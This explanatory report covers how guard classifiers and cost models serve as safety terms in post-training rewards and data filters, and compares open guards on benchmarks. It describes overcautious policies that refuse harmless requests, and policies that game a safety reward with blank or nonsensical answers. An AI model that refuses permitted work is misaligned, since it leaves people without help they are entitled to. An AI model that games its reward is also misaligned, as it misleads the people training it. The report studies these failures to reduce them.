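# Open safety classifiers and cost models as harmlessness terms in post-training rewards

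## What a safety term in the reward is for

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers requests. Developers train the model, called the policy, with chosen examples and with rewards, and most of the rewards measure how helpful an answer is. A safety term is the part of the reward, or a constraint on it, that penalises harmful answers. Training produces far more answers than people could read, so a second model has to assess them. This may be a safety classifier (also called a guard model), which labels a prompt or an answer as safe or harmful, often with a category of harm. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are downloadable examples. It may also be a cost model, which developers train on human harm labels and comparisons to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

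### From examples to rewards

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 such examples. Its team had noticed that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, and thought annotators' time might be better spent comparing answers.

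Comparisons are the raw material of preference training. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs as they stand: it makes the better answer likelier and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers along the way. The other route is to fit a reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). Developers fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts what people choose:

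$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,A) - R(x,B))}}$$

A lead of two points, for example, means that about 88% of annotators should prefer A.

Then, during reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard method, does this in small, bounded steps and trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward.

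Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the extra network. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers; Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, use eight. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

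Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, so if all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Most recipes also subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's answer probabilities away from those of the starting model:

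$$r_{\text{total}} = R(x,y) - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight on the KL penalty for moving away from π₀. Meta set β at 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones, to keep training stable and to limit reward hacking, in which answers score well with the reward model but badly with people. Anthropic's researchers used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Kim and colleagues also use 0.001. With β that small, the KL penalty will probably not stop the policy from drifting toward whatever the reward favours, so the choice of reward matters a lot.

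### Why neither goal works alone

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies and is more complete and better structured. An annotator who judges only helpfulness should pick the second, and a reward model trained on such judgements will score it higher.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured how strong this effect is. They trained small reward models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on human comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both, then tested which of two answers each model scored higher. On dangerous requests, the helpfulness-only models scored the refusal above the harmful answer in 0.22% of cases, against 95.78% for the harmlessness-only models. On harmless requests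 that sound dangerous, the helpfulness-only models scored a proper answer above a refusal in 91.36% of cases, against 5.76% for the harmlessness-only models. Each kind of reward model therefore usually prefers the wrong answer on the other's task, even before any policy has trained on it. Reward models trained on both kinds of data were mediocre on the same two tests, at 41.56% and 63.91% respectively. Larger reward models may well do better, but the result is a reason to score harm separately.

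Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request, mostly because the request looks like a harmful one. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) tries to fix this with separate rewards for harmless prompts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, attribute over-refusal to generalisation from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts and leads it to refuse harmless ones too.

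In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this happened because a curt "I can't answer that" already scores very well on harmful prompts, and learning to recognise those prompts is easier than learning to help. The data made this worse because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two answers, so the comparisons taught the policy what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a bad request looks like. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, adds that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, and notes that an assistant that answers "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts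 partly solved the problem.

The same collapse occurs with newer methods. When Kim and colleagues trained a policy only on harmful prompts with a safety reward, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers got shorter, and the policy began refusing harmless requests too. They point out that a policy could also earn the reward without refusing. If asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, for example, it could give a blank answer or say that cocktails are sweet.

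Alibaba's Qwen team ran perhaps the cleanest test, in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if the classifier passed the output as safe and 0 otherwise. With thinking mode off, the share of answers that a different classifier judged safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the policy must have refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts; if it covers only the harmful ones, it does not measure over-refusal. The policy did not refuse everything, since its score on a mathematics competition barely changed and its win rate on general requests fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. The rise in refusals seems to have been largely limited to prompts like those used in training, which were all harmful.

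### A toy example

Suppose one user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account, and another asks how to get back into their own after forgetting the password. The policy can comply by giving step-by-step instructions, refuse, or give a safe and useful answer. For the first user, a safe and useful answer would say that the break-in is illegal and explain how to ask for shared photos back. For the second, it would offer general advice and point to the provider's help page. The scores below are invented.

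| Request | Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-partner's account | Comply | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ex-partner's account | Refuse | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ex-partner's account | Safe and useful | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Own account | Comply | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Own account | Refuse | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Own account | Safe and useful | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If h is the only reward, the best policy complies with both requests and helps the first user break in. If s is the only reward, refusing both requests earns the maximum. Refusing only the first, as a sensible person would want, earns the same reward.

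GRPO then tends to favour whichever kind of harmless answer is already more common. Suppose the policy samples eight answers to the first user, of which two comply, four refuse, and two are safe and useful. The average reward is 0.75. Every harmless answer gets the same positive advantage, but there are twice as many refusals to reinforce, so refusal gains more. Once all eight answers are harmless, the advantages are zero and the mix of refusals and useful answers stops changing.

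Judges also make mistakes, which can break the tie in favor of refusal. Suppose the classifier never flags a refusal but wrongly flags one in ten safe and useful answers to the first user, because they are about getting into accounts. Those answers then have an average safety score of 0.9, and refusal becomes the highest-scoring reply.

Combine the two scores as h + w·s, where w is the weight on safety. Complying with the first user earns 0.9, refusing earns 0.1 + w, and the safe and useful answer earns 0.5 + 0.9w on average. The safe and useful answer scores highest only if w is between about 0.44 and 4. The policy helps with the break-in if w is below that range and refuses if w is above it. If the classifier wrongly flags 40% of the safe and useful answers, the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 1. At 50%, no weight makes the safe and useful answer score highest, at least while the reward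 is a plain sum.

Multiplying the scores, as in the last column, removes the need for a weight, and a clearly harmful answer earns nothing however helpful it is. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, used this product to train OpenAI's GPT-5. They had found that the earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, then flatly refused a rewording that asked for the same information, because its training had centred on the user's apparent intent. They therefore judged the output instead of the intent, and taught the model to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Their helpfulness score also credits a well-explained refusal, which would raise the 0.1 in the toy example.

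### Where the judge can act

A developer can use the judge to filter the training data before training the policy on it. Yuan and colleagues gave a judge model the written safety policy and had it discard fine-tuning examples with unsafe answers. In rejection sampling, the developer draws several answers from the policy itself, discards those that fail the judge's test and trains the policy on the rest. Filtering can only select from existing answers, but a single round gives the policy little chance to adapt to the judge's errors.

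When a safety judge is a term in the reward, it scores every answer that the policy samples during training, so training can discourage harmful behaviour that no dataset anticipated. But a harmful answer that the judge rates as safe with high confidence (a confident miss) earns the full safety reward each time the policy samples it, so training makes that answer more likely.

A developer can also use the judge to define a constraint, so that training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost of the answers below a limit. The developer chooses the limit, and the training algorithm sets the weight on the cost. In Dai and colleagues' method, the algorithm raises the weight while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it afterwards. A developer can combine these uses, as in OpenAI's recipe for GPT-5, which has a judge in both the data filter and the reward.

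Two early systems established the pattern. DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), had a list of written rules. Raters judged each rule separately, and DeepMind trained a classifier on their judgments and added its output to the preference reward. DeepMind (2022) reported that participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time, and about three times as often with the original dialogue model. A year later, Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and switched between their scores. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. *Llama 2* reports that 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but that the threshold caught only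 55% of all unsafe answers, so Meta relied heavily on the tags. The switch looks dated, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) still pairs a large helpfulness model with a smaller safety model.

### What the benchmarks count

Studies of safety terms report their results on a handful of public test sets. The most common measure is the attack success rate, which *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines as the share of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour, as judged by a classifier. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many evaluations count any answer that does not refuse as a success, even an incoherent one. Its own score is zero for a refusal and otherwise the average of how specific and how convincing the answer is, each rated from 0 to 1. A policy that refuses everything gets a perfect result on both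 of these benchmarks and the worst possible result on XSTest's harmless prompts and on OR-Bench, so results on harmful prompts and results on harmless ones mean little without each other.

| Benchmark | What it counts | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Share of attacks that succeed, over 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only | Lower |
| StrongREJECT | How specific and convincing the answers to 313 forbidden prompts are | Lower |
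| WildJailbreak (test set) | Harmful answers to 2,000 harmful prompts; refusals of 210 harmless ones | Lower on both |
| XSTest | Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful, with truly harmful ones for contrast | Lower on the harmless prompts |
| OR-Bench | Refusals of harmless prompts that language models rewrote to look toxic | Lower |
| AlpacaEval | How often a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's, on general instructions | Higher |
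| Arena-Hard | The same kind of win rate, on harder user requests | Higher |

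## Choosing an open safety classifier

Most open safety classifiers are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to generate a verdict instead of a reply. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set the pattern at Meta with a template that holds the task, a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. Filled in with their own example, it looks roughly like this:

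| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the assistant's messages for unsafe content |
| Categories | O1: Violence and Hate; O2: Sexual Content; O3: Criminal Planning (each with a description of what is and isn't allowed) |
| Conversation | A user asks how to buy a tiger in America; the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo |
| Output format | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line; if unsafe, the violated categories on the second |
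| Guard's output | unsafe, O3 |

A classifier that checks only the user's question outputs "safe", since there is nothing wrong with asking how to buy a tiger. A safety term needs the version that checks the answer. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says the template for that version still includes the question because it gives important context.

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token, so the verdict comes with a probability attached. In Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card, the score is simply the probability that the first token is "unsafe". Other guards answer a yes-or-no question about harm. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, a paper on the French company Mistral's guard, ignore every token except those two:

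$$s = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If the guard gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Mistral flags anything that scores above 0.5. *ShieldGemma* (2024) introduces Google's guard, which uses the same ratio with two extra settings that can make the scores less extreme.

A developer can get a score from a classifier only if the verdict comes first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning before the label, so each verdict takes longer and the developer gets a label instead of a score.

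### The main families

Meta has released four generations of Llama Guard. The Allen Institute for AI followed with WildGuard. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, trained it to classify three things at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. They included the third because harm labels don't identify needless refusals. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless, so they get the same harm label.

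NVIDIA based its guards on its Aegis datasets. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) describes the second dataset, on which NVIDIA trained Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (also called NemoGuard). Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025. The newest guard here, from November 2026, is HaloGuard 2.0, by the startup Astroware AI (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026).

| Guard | Parameters | Harm categories | Languages | Training data | Labels refusals |
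|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7B | 6 | English | About 10,500 human-labelled examples | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B, 8B | 14 | 8 | The earlier English data plus new human and synthetic data | No |
| WildGuard | 7B | 13 in the training data, none in the output | Mostly English | 86,759 items, largely synthetic | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B, 27B | 6 | English | 10,500 examples, mostly synthetic, with human labels | No |
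| NemoGuard | 8B | 12, plus 9 finer ones | English | Aegis 2.0, a set of 34,248 samples | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 8 for answers, 9 for prompts | 119 | 1.19 million samples | Yes |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8B | 29 harmful policies | English; 17 in a second version | 584,575 answers (English version) | No |

Llama Guard 2 is an 8B model built on Llama 3. Llama Guard 4 has 12B parameters and the same 14 default categories as Llama Guard 3, and it also accepts images. Meta optimised it for English and leaves testing in other languages to developers. NVIDIA followed NemoGuard with a third version in October 2025, built on Llama 3.1 8B (NVIDIA, 2025).

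With some newer guards, the developer writes the rules into each input instead of relying on a fixed list, so changing the rules requires no retraining. These guards include gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) and Shieldstral (3B), which came out on August 4, 2026, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Shieldstral covers 12 languages, and Mistral trained it on about 54 million samples, many of which pair one text with several different questions.

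To test how well guards follow unfamiliar rules, Calvi and colleagues generated pairs of texts, one breaking the rule being tested and the other breaking a neighbouring rule. A guard that only detects harm in general misclassifies half of the texts. On this test gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). The result is easier to believe because Mistral wrote the test and its own guard, Shieldstral, came second.

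These guards can also label refusals if the developer asks them to. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card reports refusal-detection F1 scores on WildGuard's test set of 93.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard, 90.3% for Shieldstral, 90.1% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 88.6% for WildGuard.

Llama Guard is also adjustable, but less so. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories it was given. A developer can therefore drop or rewrite a category, though changing the original list too much will probably reduce accuracy.

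The licences also differ. Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Llama Guard 3 has a custom Meta licence, and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page lists Llama Guard 4 under the Llama 4 Community Model License. NVIDIA's third Nemotron guard is covered by both NVIDIA's open model licence and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. Developers who plan to train a model on a guard's outputs should read its licence terms first.

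### Accuracy, and who measured it

The most quoted comparison is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and Qwen makes one of the guards compared. WildGuard's scores there are identical to those its own developers had published, which suggests that Qwen copied at least some figures instead of rerunning the tests. Mistral and Astroware have since added their own guards and a few others to the comparison. The table shows F1 on answers, which matters more for a safety term than F1 on prompts. The average also covers HarmBench and BeaverTails.

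| Guard | SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average of six | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 66.1 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 | Qwen |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 | 63.7 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 68.9 | Qwen |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 81.4 | Qwen |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.6 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 52.4 | 65.6 | Qwen |
| NemoGuard 8B | 57.6 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 77.5 | 78.1 | Qwen |
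| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (strict) | 66.6 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 76.3 | 81.3 | Qwen |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 69.8 | 86.1 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 | Qwen |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 70.5 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 | Qwen |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 63.8 | 75.2 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 | Mistral |
| Nemotron 3.5 4B | 63.2 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 | Mistral |
| Shieldstral 3B | 62.0 | 87.2 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 82.5 | Mistral |
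| HaloGuard 2.0 0.8B | 81.7 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 | Astroware |

Eight of these twelve guards average between 80 and 84, and a difference of a point or two isn't a good reason to choose one over another. WildGuardTest contains only 282 harmful answers, and its human annotators agreed only moderately on which answers were harmful, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores also depend on the testing set-up. Qwen reports an F1 of 49.9 for the 9B ShieldGemma on the answers in WildGuardTest, while Mistral reports 34.5.

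HaloGuard's average needs the most caution. Lenin and colleagues built part of its training data from the errors that earlier versions made on these same six test sets, and they chose its thresholds on those sets too. They kept the test items out of training, and choosing the thresholds on half of each test set lowered the average only to 83.3. But that check doesn't show whether the training data raised the scores, so HaloGuard's 11-point lead on SafeRLHF may not carry over to new answers.

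Qwen's headline averages are also flattering because they use the better score from Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes on each test set. For prompts, this gives the 8B guard an average of 90.0. Using either mode throughout gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard from 2025. The choice barely matters for answers, where Qwen's average of 83.9, which includes an extra test of its own, falls to 83.6 in strict mode. Qwen also gives two different figures for the 4B guard on WildGuardTest's prompts, 85.6 and 88.4.

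The gaps are much larger outside English. On a 17-language test of answers, WildGuard's F1 is 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard-4B's is about 79 in both. On Qwen's test of the reasoning that some models write before they answer, Qwen3Guard-4B scores 84.0 in strict mode, compared with 71.4 for WildGuard and 59.3 for Llama Guard 4.

### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard has two modes because it can label a text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". "Controversial" means that the text's harmfulness depends on context or that reasonable applications would treat the text differently. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

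The Qwen team noticed that the mix of training examples shifts a guard's boundary between safe and unsafe. Doubling the share of safe examples, for instance, made the guard more permissive. So the team split its data in half and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked text as "controversial" where the two labels conflicted. The team later used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors, which raised F1 on answers by 0.5 points in strict mode.

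To see what the label adds, Qwen trained the 4B guard with and without it, before that correction:

| Test set | Without the label | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SafeRLHF (answers) | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| XSTest (answers) | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |

Loose mode gains almost 10 points on ToxicChat and loses almost 11 on Aegis. Neither mode is more accurate overall, and choosing between them requires knowing how lenient the test set's labellers were. The label lets developers move the boundary without retraining. The two modes differ by no more than 7 points on answers, compared with almost 16 on prompts. Qwen explains that some benchmark authors let borderline prompts through and trust the model to answer them safely, while others block them. A judge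 that scores only answers avoids much of this problem.

NVIDIA had already released its first Aegis guard in a "defensive" and a "permissive" version. Rao and colleagues used each as a filter on a chat model that complied with 79.8% of harmful test prompts without a filter. With the defensive version, the system complied with 12.4% of harmful prompts and refused 16.0% of harmless ones. With the permissive version, the figures were 32.7% and 3.6%. WildGuard did far better, at 2.4% and 0.4%, though its developers had made some of its training data with the same method as the test prompts.

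### Choosing a guard means choosing a safety policy

A guard's safety policy is its written rules about what counts as harmful (not the policy in training). The rules differ more than the category names suggest. Under its "specialized advice" category, Llama Guard 3 counts specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Llama Guard 1 counts even a supportive reply to a user with thoughts of self-harm as a violation if it doesn't link to health resources. ShieldGemma's rules forbid profanity, but HaloGuard's allow a rude answer as long as it doesn't help anyone do harm.

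Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers demonstrably false information about governments, historical events and public figures. Qwen tested this category on its own Chinese dataset, where all three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored about 90 on answers in strict mode and no other guard scored above 47. A model trained against Qwen3Guard will presumably absorb some of Qwen's views on which political claims are false. Developers, at least those outside China, should check what the guard flags in this category before they use it.

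Each guard tends to do best on test sets that follow its own rules. On the answers in ShieldGemma's test set, the 27B ShieldGemma has an F1 of 75.8 and WildGuard 65.6. On WildGuard's test set, WildGuard scores 75.4 and ShieldGemma 52.4. Llama Guard 3 scores 93.9 on Meta's internal test, where it wrongly flags only 4% of harmless answers, but 45.2 on SafeRLHF. Meta says guards are hard to compare partly because their rules differ. Rules probably don't fully explain these differences in scores, since guards also do better on the kinds of text they were trained on.

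Lenin and colleagues tried to separate these causes by reviewing 3,107 errors of an intermediate version of their guard. They judged 66.6% to be genuine mistakes, 19.4% to be wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to be policy differences, with some errors counted twice. They judged their own guard by their own rules, so the share of genuine mistakes may be too low. Still, even a perfect guard would score well below 100 on these test sets.

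A developer should therefore start from its own rules. A few hundred of its model's answers, labelled by hand under those rules, will be a better guide to which guard fits than any of the averages above.

### What guards learn from their training labels

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited WildGuard's training data in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. The data contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". In the training data of another guard, GuardReasoner, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". These labels may well be right, since a plain refusal does no harm, but guards trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Guards trained on Aegis 2 data do this less, and there is a repair that doesn't require retraining.

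The difference seems to come from the variety of safe answers in the training data. NVIDIA added 5,200 synthetic safe answers to Aegis 2, some of which offer other help, explain the possible harm or steer toward a safer topic. A safety term should encourage such answers, so it makes sense to prefer a guard trained on many of them.

A guard can also learn to classify the prompt instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of answers, each with one harmful and one safe answer to the same prompt. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in the rest. In its training data, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so the prompt alone was often enough to predict the label. The team then trained a copy on about 106,000 more answers, with a harmful counterpart for every safe one,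 and averaged the two models' weights, after which false alarms fell by 38%.

For GRPO this fault would be serious, since the safety term has no effect when every answer to a prompt gets the same verdict.

### Judges for moderation and judges for training

Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that checks each token as the model generates it. This is useful for moderation, where a guard has to be fast and ideally stops an answer before the user has read it. However, the 4B streaming guard averages 81.0 on the six answer tests, against 83.6 for the ordinary one. During training, the guard scores complete answers and no user is waiting, so there is no reason to accept the streaming version's lower score.

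Total compute still matters, because a run that samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts needs 80,000 verdicts. Shieldstral generates one token per verdict and fits on a 16-gigabyte GPU. A guard that reasons before giving a verdict needs many times more compute, which may be fine for filtering a dataset once but is harder to justify inside a training loop.

False alarms do more damage in training than in moderation, where each one blocks a single answer to a single user. In training, they can push the policy toward refusal, as in the toy example, and F1 does not show them separately. HaloGuard 2.0 has one of the highest averages in the table, yet it wrongly flags 14.3% of the harmless answers across the six test sets and 27% of those in Aegis 2.0. The more relevant figure is the false-alarm rate on helpful answers to sensitive questions.

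A low average error rate isn't enough either, since training can make a single confident miss common.

A judge for training should also give a score, or at least more than two labels, so that answers in a group can differ in reward. It also helps if the judge detects refusals. Qwen3Guard-4B finds 98.4% of the refusals in WildGuardTest, but about one in six of the answers it labels as refusals isn't one, so a reward that penalises refusals would wrongly penalise those answers. A guard from another developer is worth keeping out of the reward so that it can be used to check the trained model later.

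Qwen3Guard-4B looks like the best starting point for a general assistant. It is among the most accurate at judging answers, works in many languages, labels refusals and has a permissive licence. Its political category is the main reason to hesitate. For a developer whose rules differ a lot from Qwen's, Shieldstral is probably a better choice because it gives a score for any yes-or-no question. If extra accuracy on unusual rules is worth the compute, gpt-oss-safeguard is probably the better option for that developer.

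## Filtering fine-tuning data and rejection samples

The simplest use for a guard is to screen the training data, so that people can check the flagged examples before the policy learns from them.

### How to filter

Ordinary fine-tuning data, such as chat logs and coding tasks, usually contains a few answers that help someone do harm. To remove them, the developer runs the guard on each prompt and its answer and drops the examples that score above a threshold. The developer also reads samples of the dropped and kept examples to find the guard's mistakes.

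The guard needs the prompt and the answer together. "Mix the two and leave them in a closed room" is good advice for flour and yeast and dangerous advice for some pairs of cleaning products. Screening by the prompt alone is worse, because it deletes every harmful request along with its refusal, and those are the examples that teach the policy to refuse. WildGuard is convenient here, since its developers designed it to take both texts as input. Its separate labels for prompt harm, answer harm and refusal lead to different actions:

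| Prompt | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless and helpful | Keep |
| Harmless | Refusal | Replace with a helpful answer, since it teaches over-refusal |
| Harmless | Harmful | Remove |
| Harmful | Refusal | Keep if it reads well |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | Keep after a second check |
| Harmful | Harmful | Remove, or use as the worse answer in a DPO pair |

For safety examples, where the prompt is deliberately harmful, a "harmless" label isn't enough, because a blank answer is harmless too. The audit by Feng and colleagues also suggests that guards can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, so an answer that apologises and then gives the instructions may pass. The developer should also check, ideally with a different model, that the answer contains a sound refusal or a useful safe alternative, and write a new answer if it doesn't.

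Some guard outputs contain no readable label. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which used WildGuard's refusal label to build training data, logged these cases separately and found one among the examples it had dropped. But in its evaluations, it counted unreadable outputs as non-refusals. A data filter with the same rule could discard good refusals without anyone noticing.

In rejection sampling, the order of the steps matters. The developer samples, say, ten answers to a prompt, discards those the guard flags, and then picks the most helpful of the rest. If the developer instead picks the most helpful answer first, the pick for a harmful prompt will often be harmful, so the guard rejects it and the prompt drops out of the data.

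Even when the guard filters the answers before the most helpful one is chosen, selection favours harmful answers that the guard missed. Suppose four of the ten answers are harmful and the guard catches three. The fourth is probably the most helpful of the seven that remain, so it becomes the training example. A strict threshold makes sense here because a false alarm removes only one of several answers. If the guard flags all ten, it is better to sample again with an instruction to refuse than to discard the prompt.

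The same scored answers can supply pairs for DPO. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is the most helpful one that the guard passes, and the worse answer is one that it flags. For a harmless prompt, the worse answer can be a needless refusal. Mistakes do more harm here than in a plain filter, because a wrong label can teach the policy to prefer the harmful answer. Using only answers whose scores are far from the threshold reduces this risk. A cost model's scores can also provide the labels.

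### What a filter throws away

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 2% are harmful, and the guard flags 75% of the harmful examples and 3% of the harmless ones. Removing everything it flags takes out 1,500 harmful examples and 2,940 harmless ones, and leaves 500 harmful ones in the data. About two thirds of the removed examples are harmless, because the dataset has 49 times as many harmless examples as harmful ones.

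Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The rates below for the lenient and strict settings are invented, as is the number of harmless examples (6,000 of the 98,000) that deal with sensitive subjects, where the guard makes most of its false alarms.

| Threshold | Harmful examples caught | Harmful examples left | Harmless examples lost | Of these, on sensitive subjects |
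|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 1,000 (1.0% of the data) | 490 | 390 of 6,000 |
| Middle | 75% | 500 (0.5%) | 2,940 | 2,040 of 6,000 |
| Strict | 90% | 200 (0.2%) | 9,800 | 4,800 of 6,000 |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one removes 300 more harmful examples, but also 6,860 more harmless ones. The last column is the most worrying because even the middle setting deletes a third of the harmless examples on sensitive subjects, compared with 1% of other harmless examples.

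Which subjects lose the most examples depends on the guard's rules. Llama Guard 3 is likely to remove medical, legal and financial advice, ShieldGemma is likely to remove answers that contain swearing, and Qwen3Guard is likely to remove some answers about politics. Most guards will probably also remove some harmless material on computer security, drugs, sexual health and crime fiction. Such material shows the policy how to answer questions that only sound dangerous, so removing it may well increase over-refusal. A developer can spot the problem by comparing each subject's share of the data before and after filtering.

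*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar problem with a code filter. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 rate coding answers for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed, which gave the best results. The same fix should work for safety filters. If an answer about medication fails the check, the developer can rewrite it and keep the question.

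### What released recipes did

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most detailed published recipes. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models on 939,344 prompts, about 12% of them for safety. The safety prompts are 50,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, some of them unanswerable rather than dangerous. The team generally kept existing answers if a person or a frontier model had written them, but had GPT-4o write new ones for WildGuardMix because the originals came from a weaker model. The filters it describes for the fine-tuning data remove empty messages, mentions of AI developers and overlaps with test sets. To get safe answers, the team seems to have relied more on who wrote them than on a guard model.

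Lambert and colleagues also retrained the 8B model without the safety data. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. That is good evidence for adding safety examples, but it doesn't test filtering. In a closer test, the team left out 100,000 real conversations from WildChat. The safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2, but the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. Removing only the harmful conversations might have kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the AlpacaEval loss.

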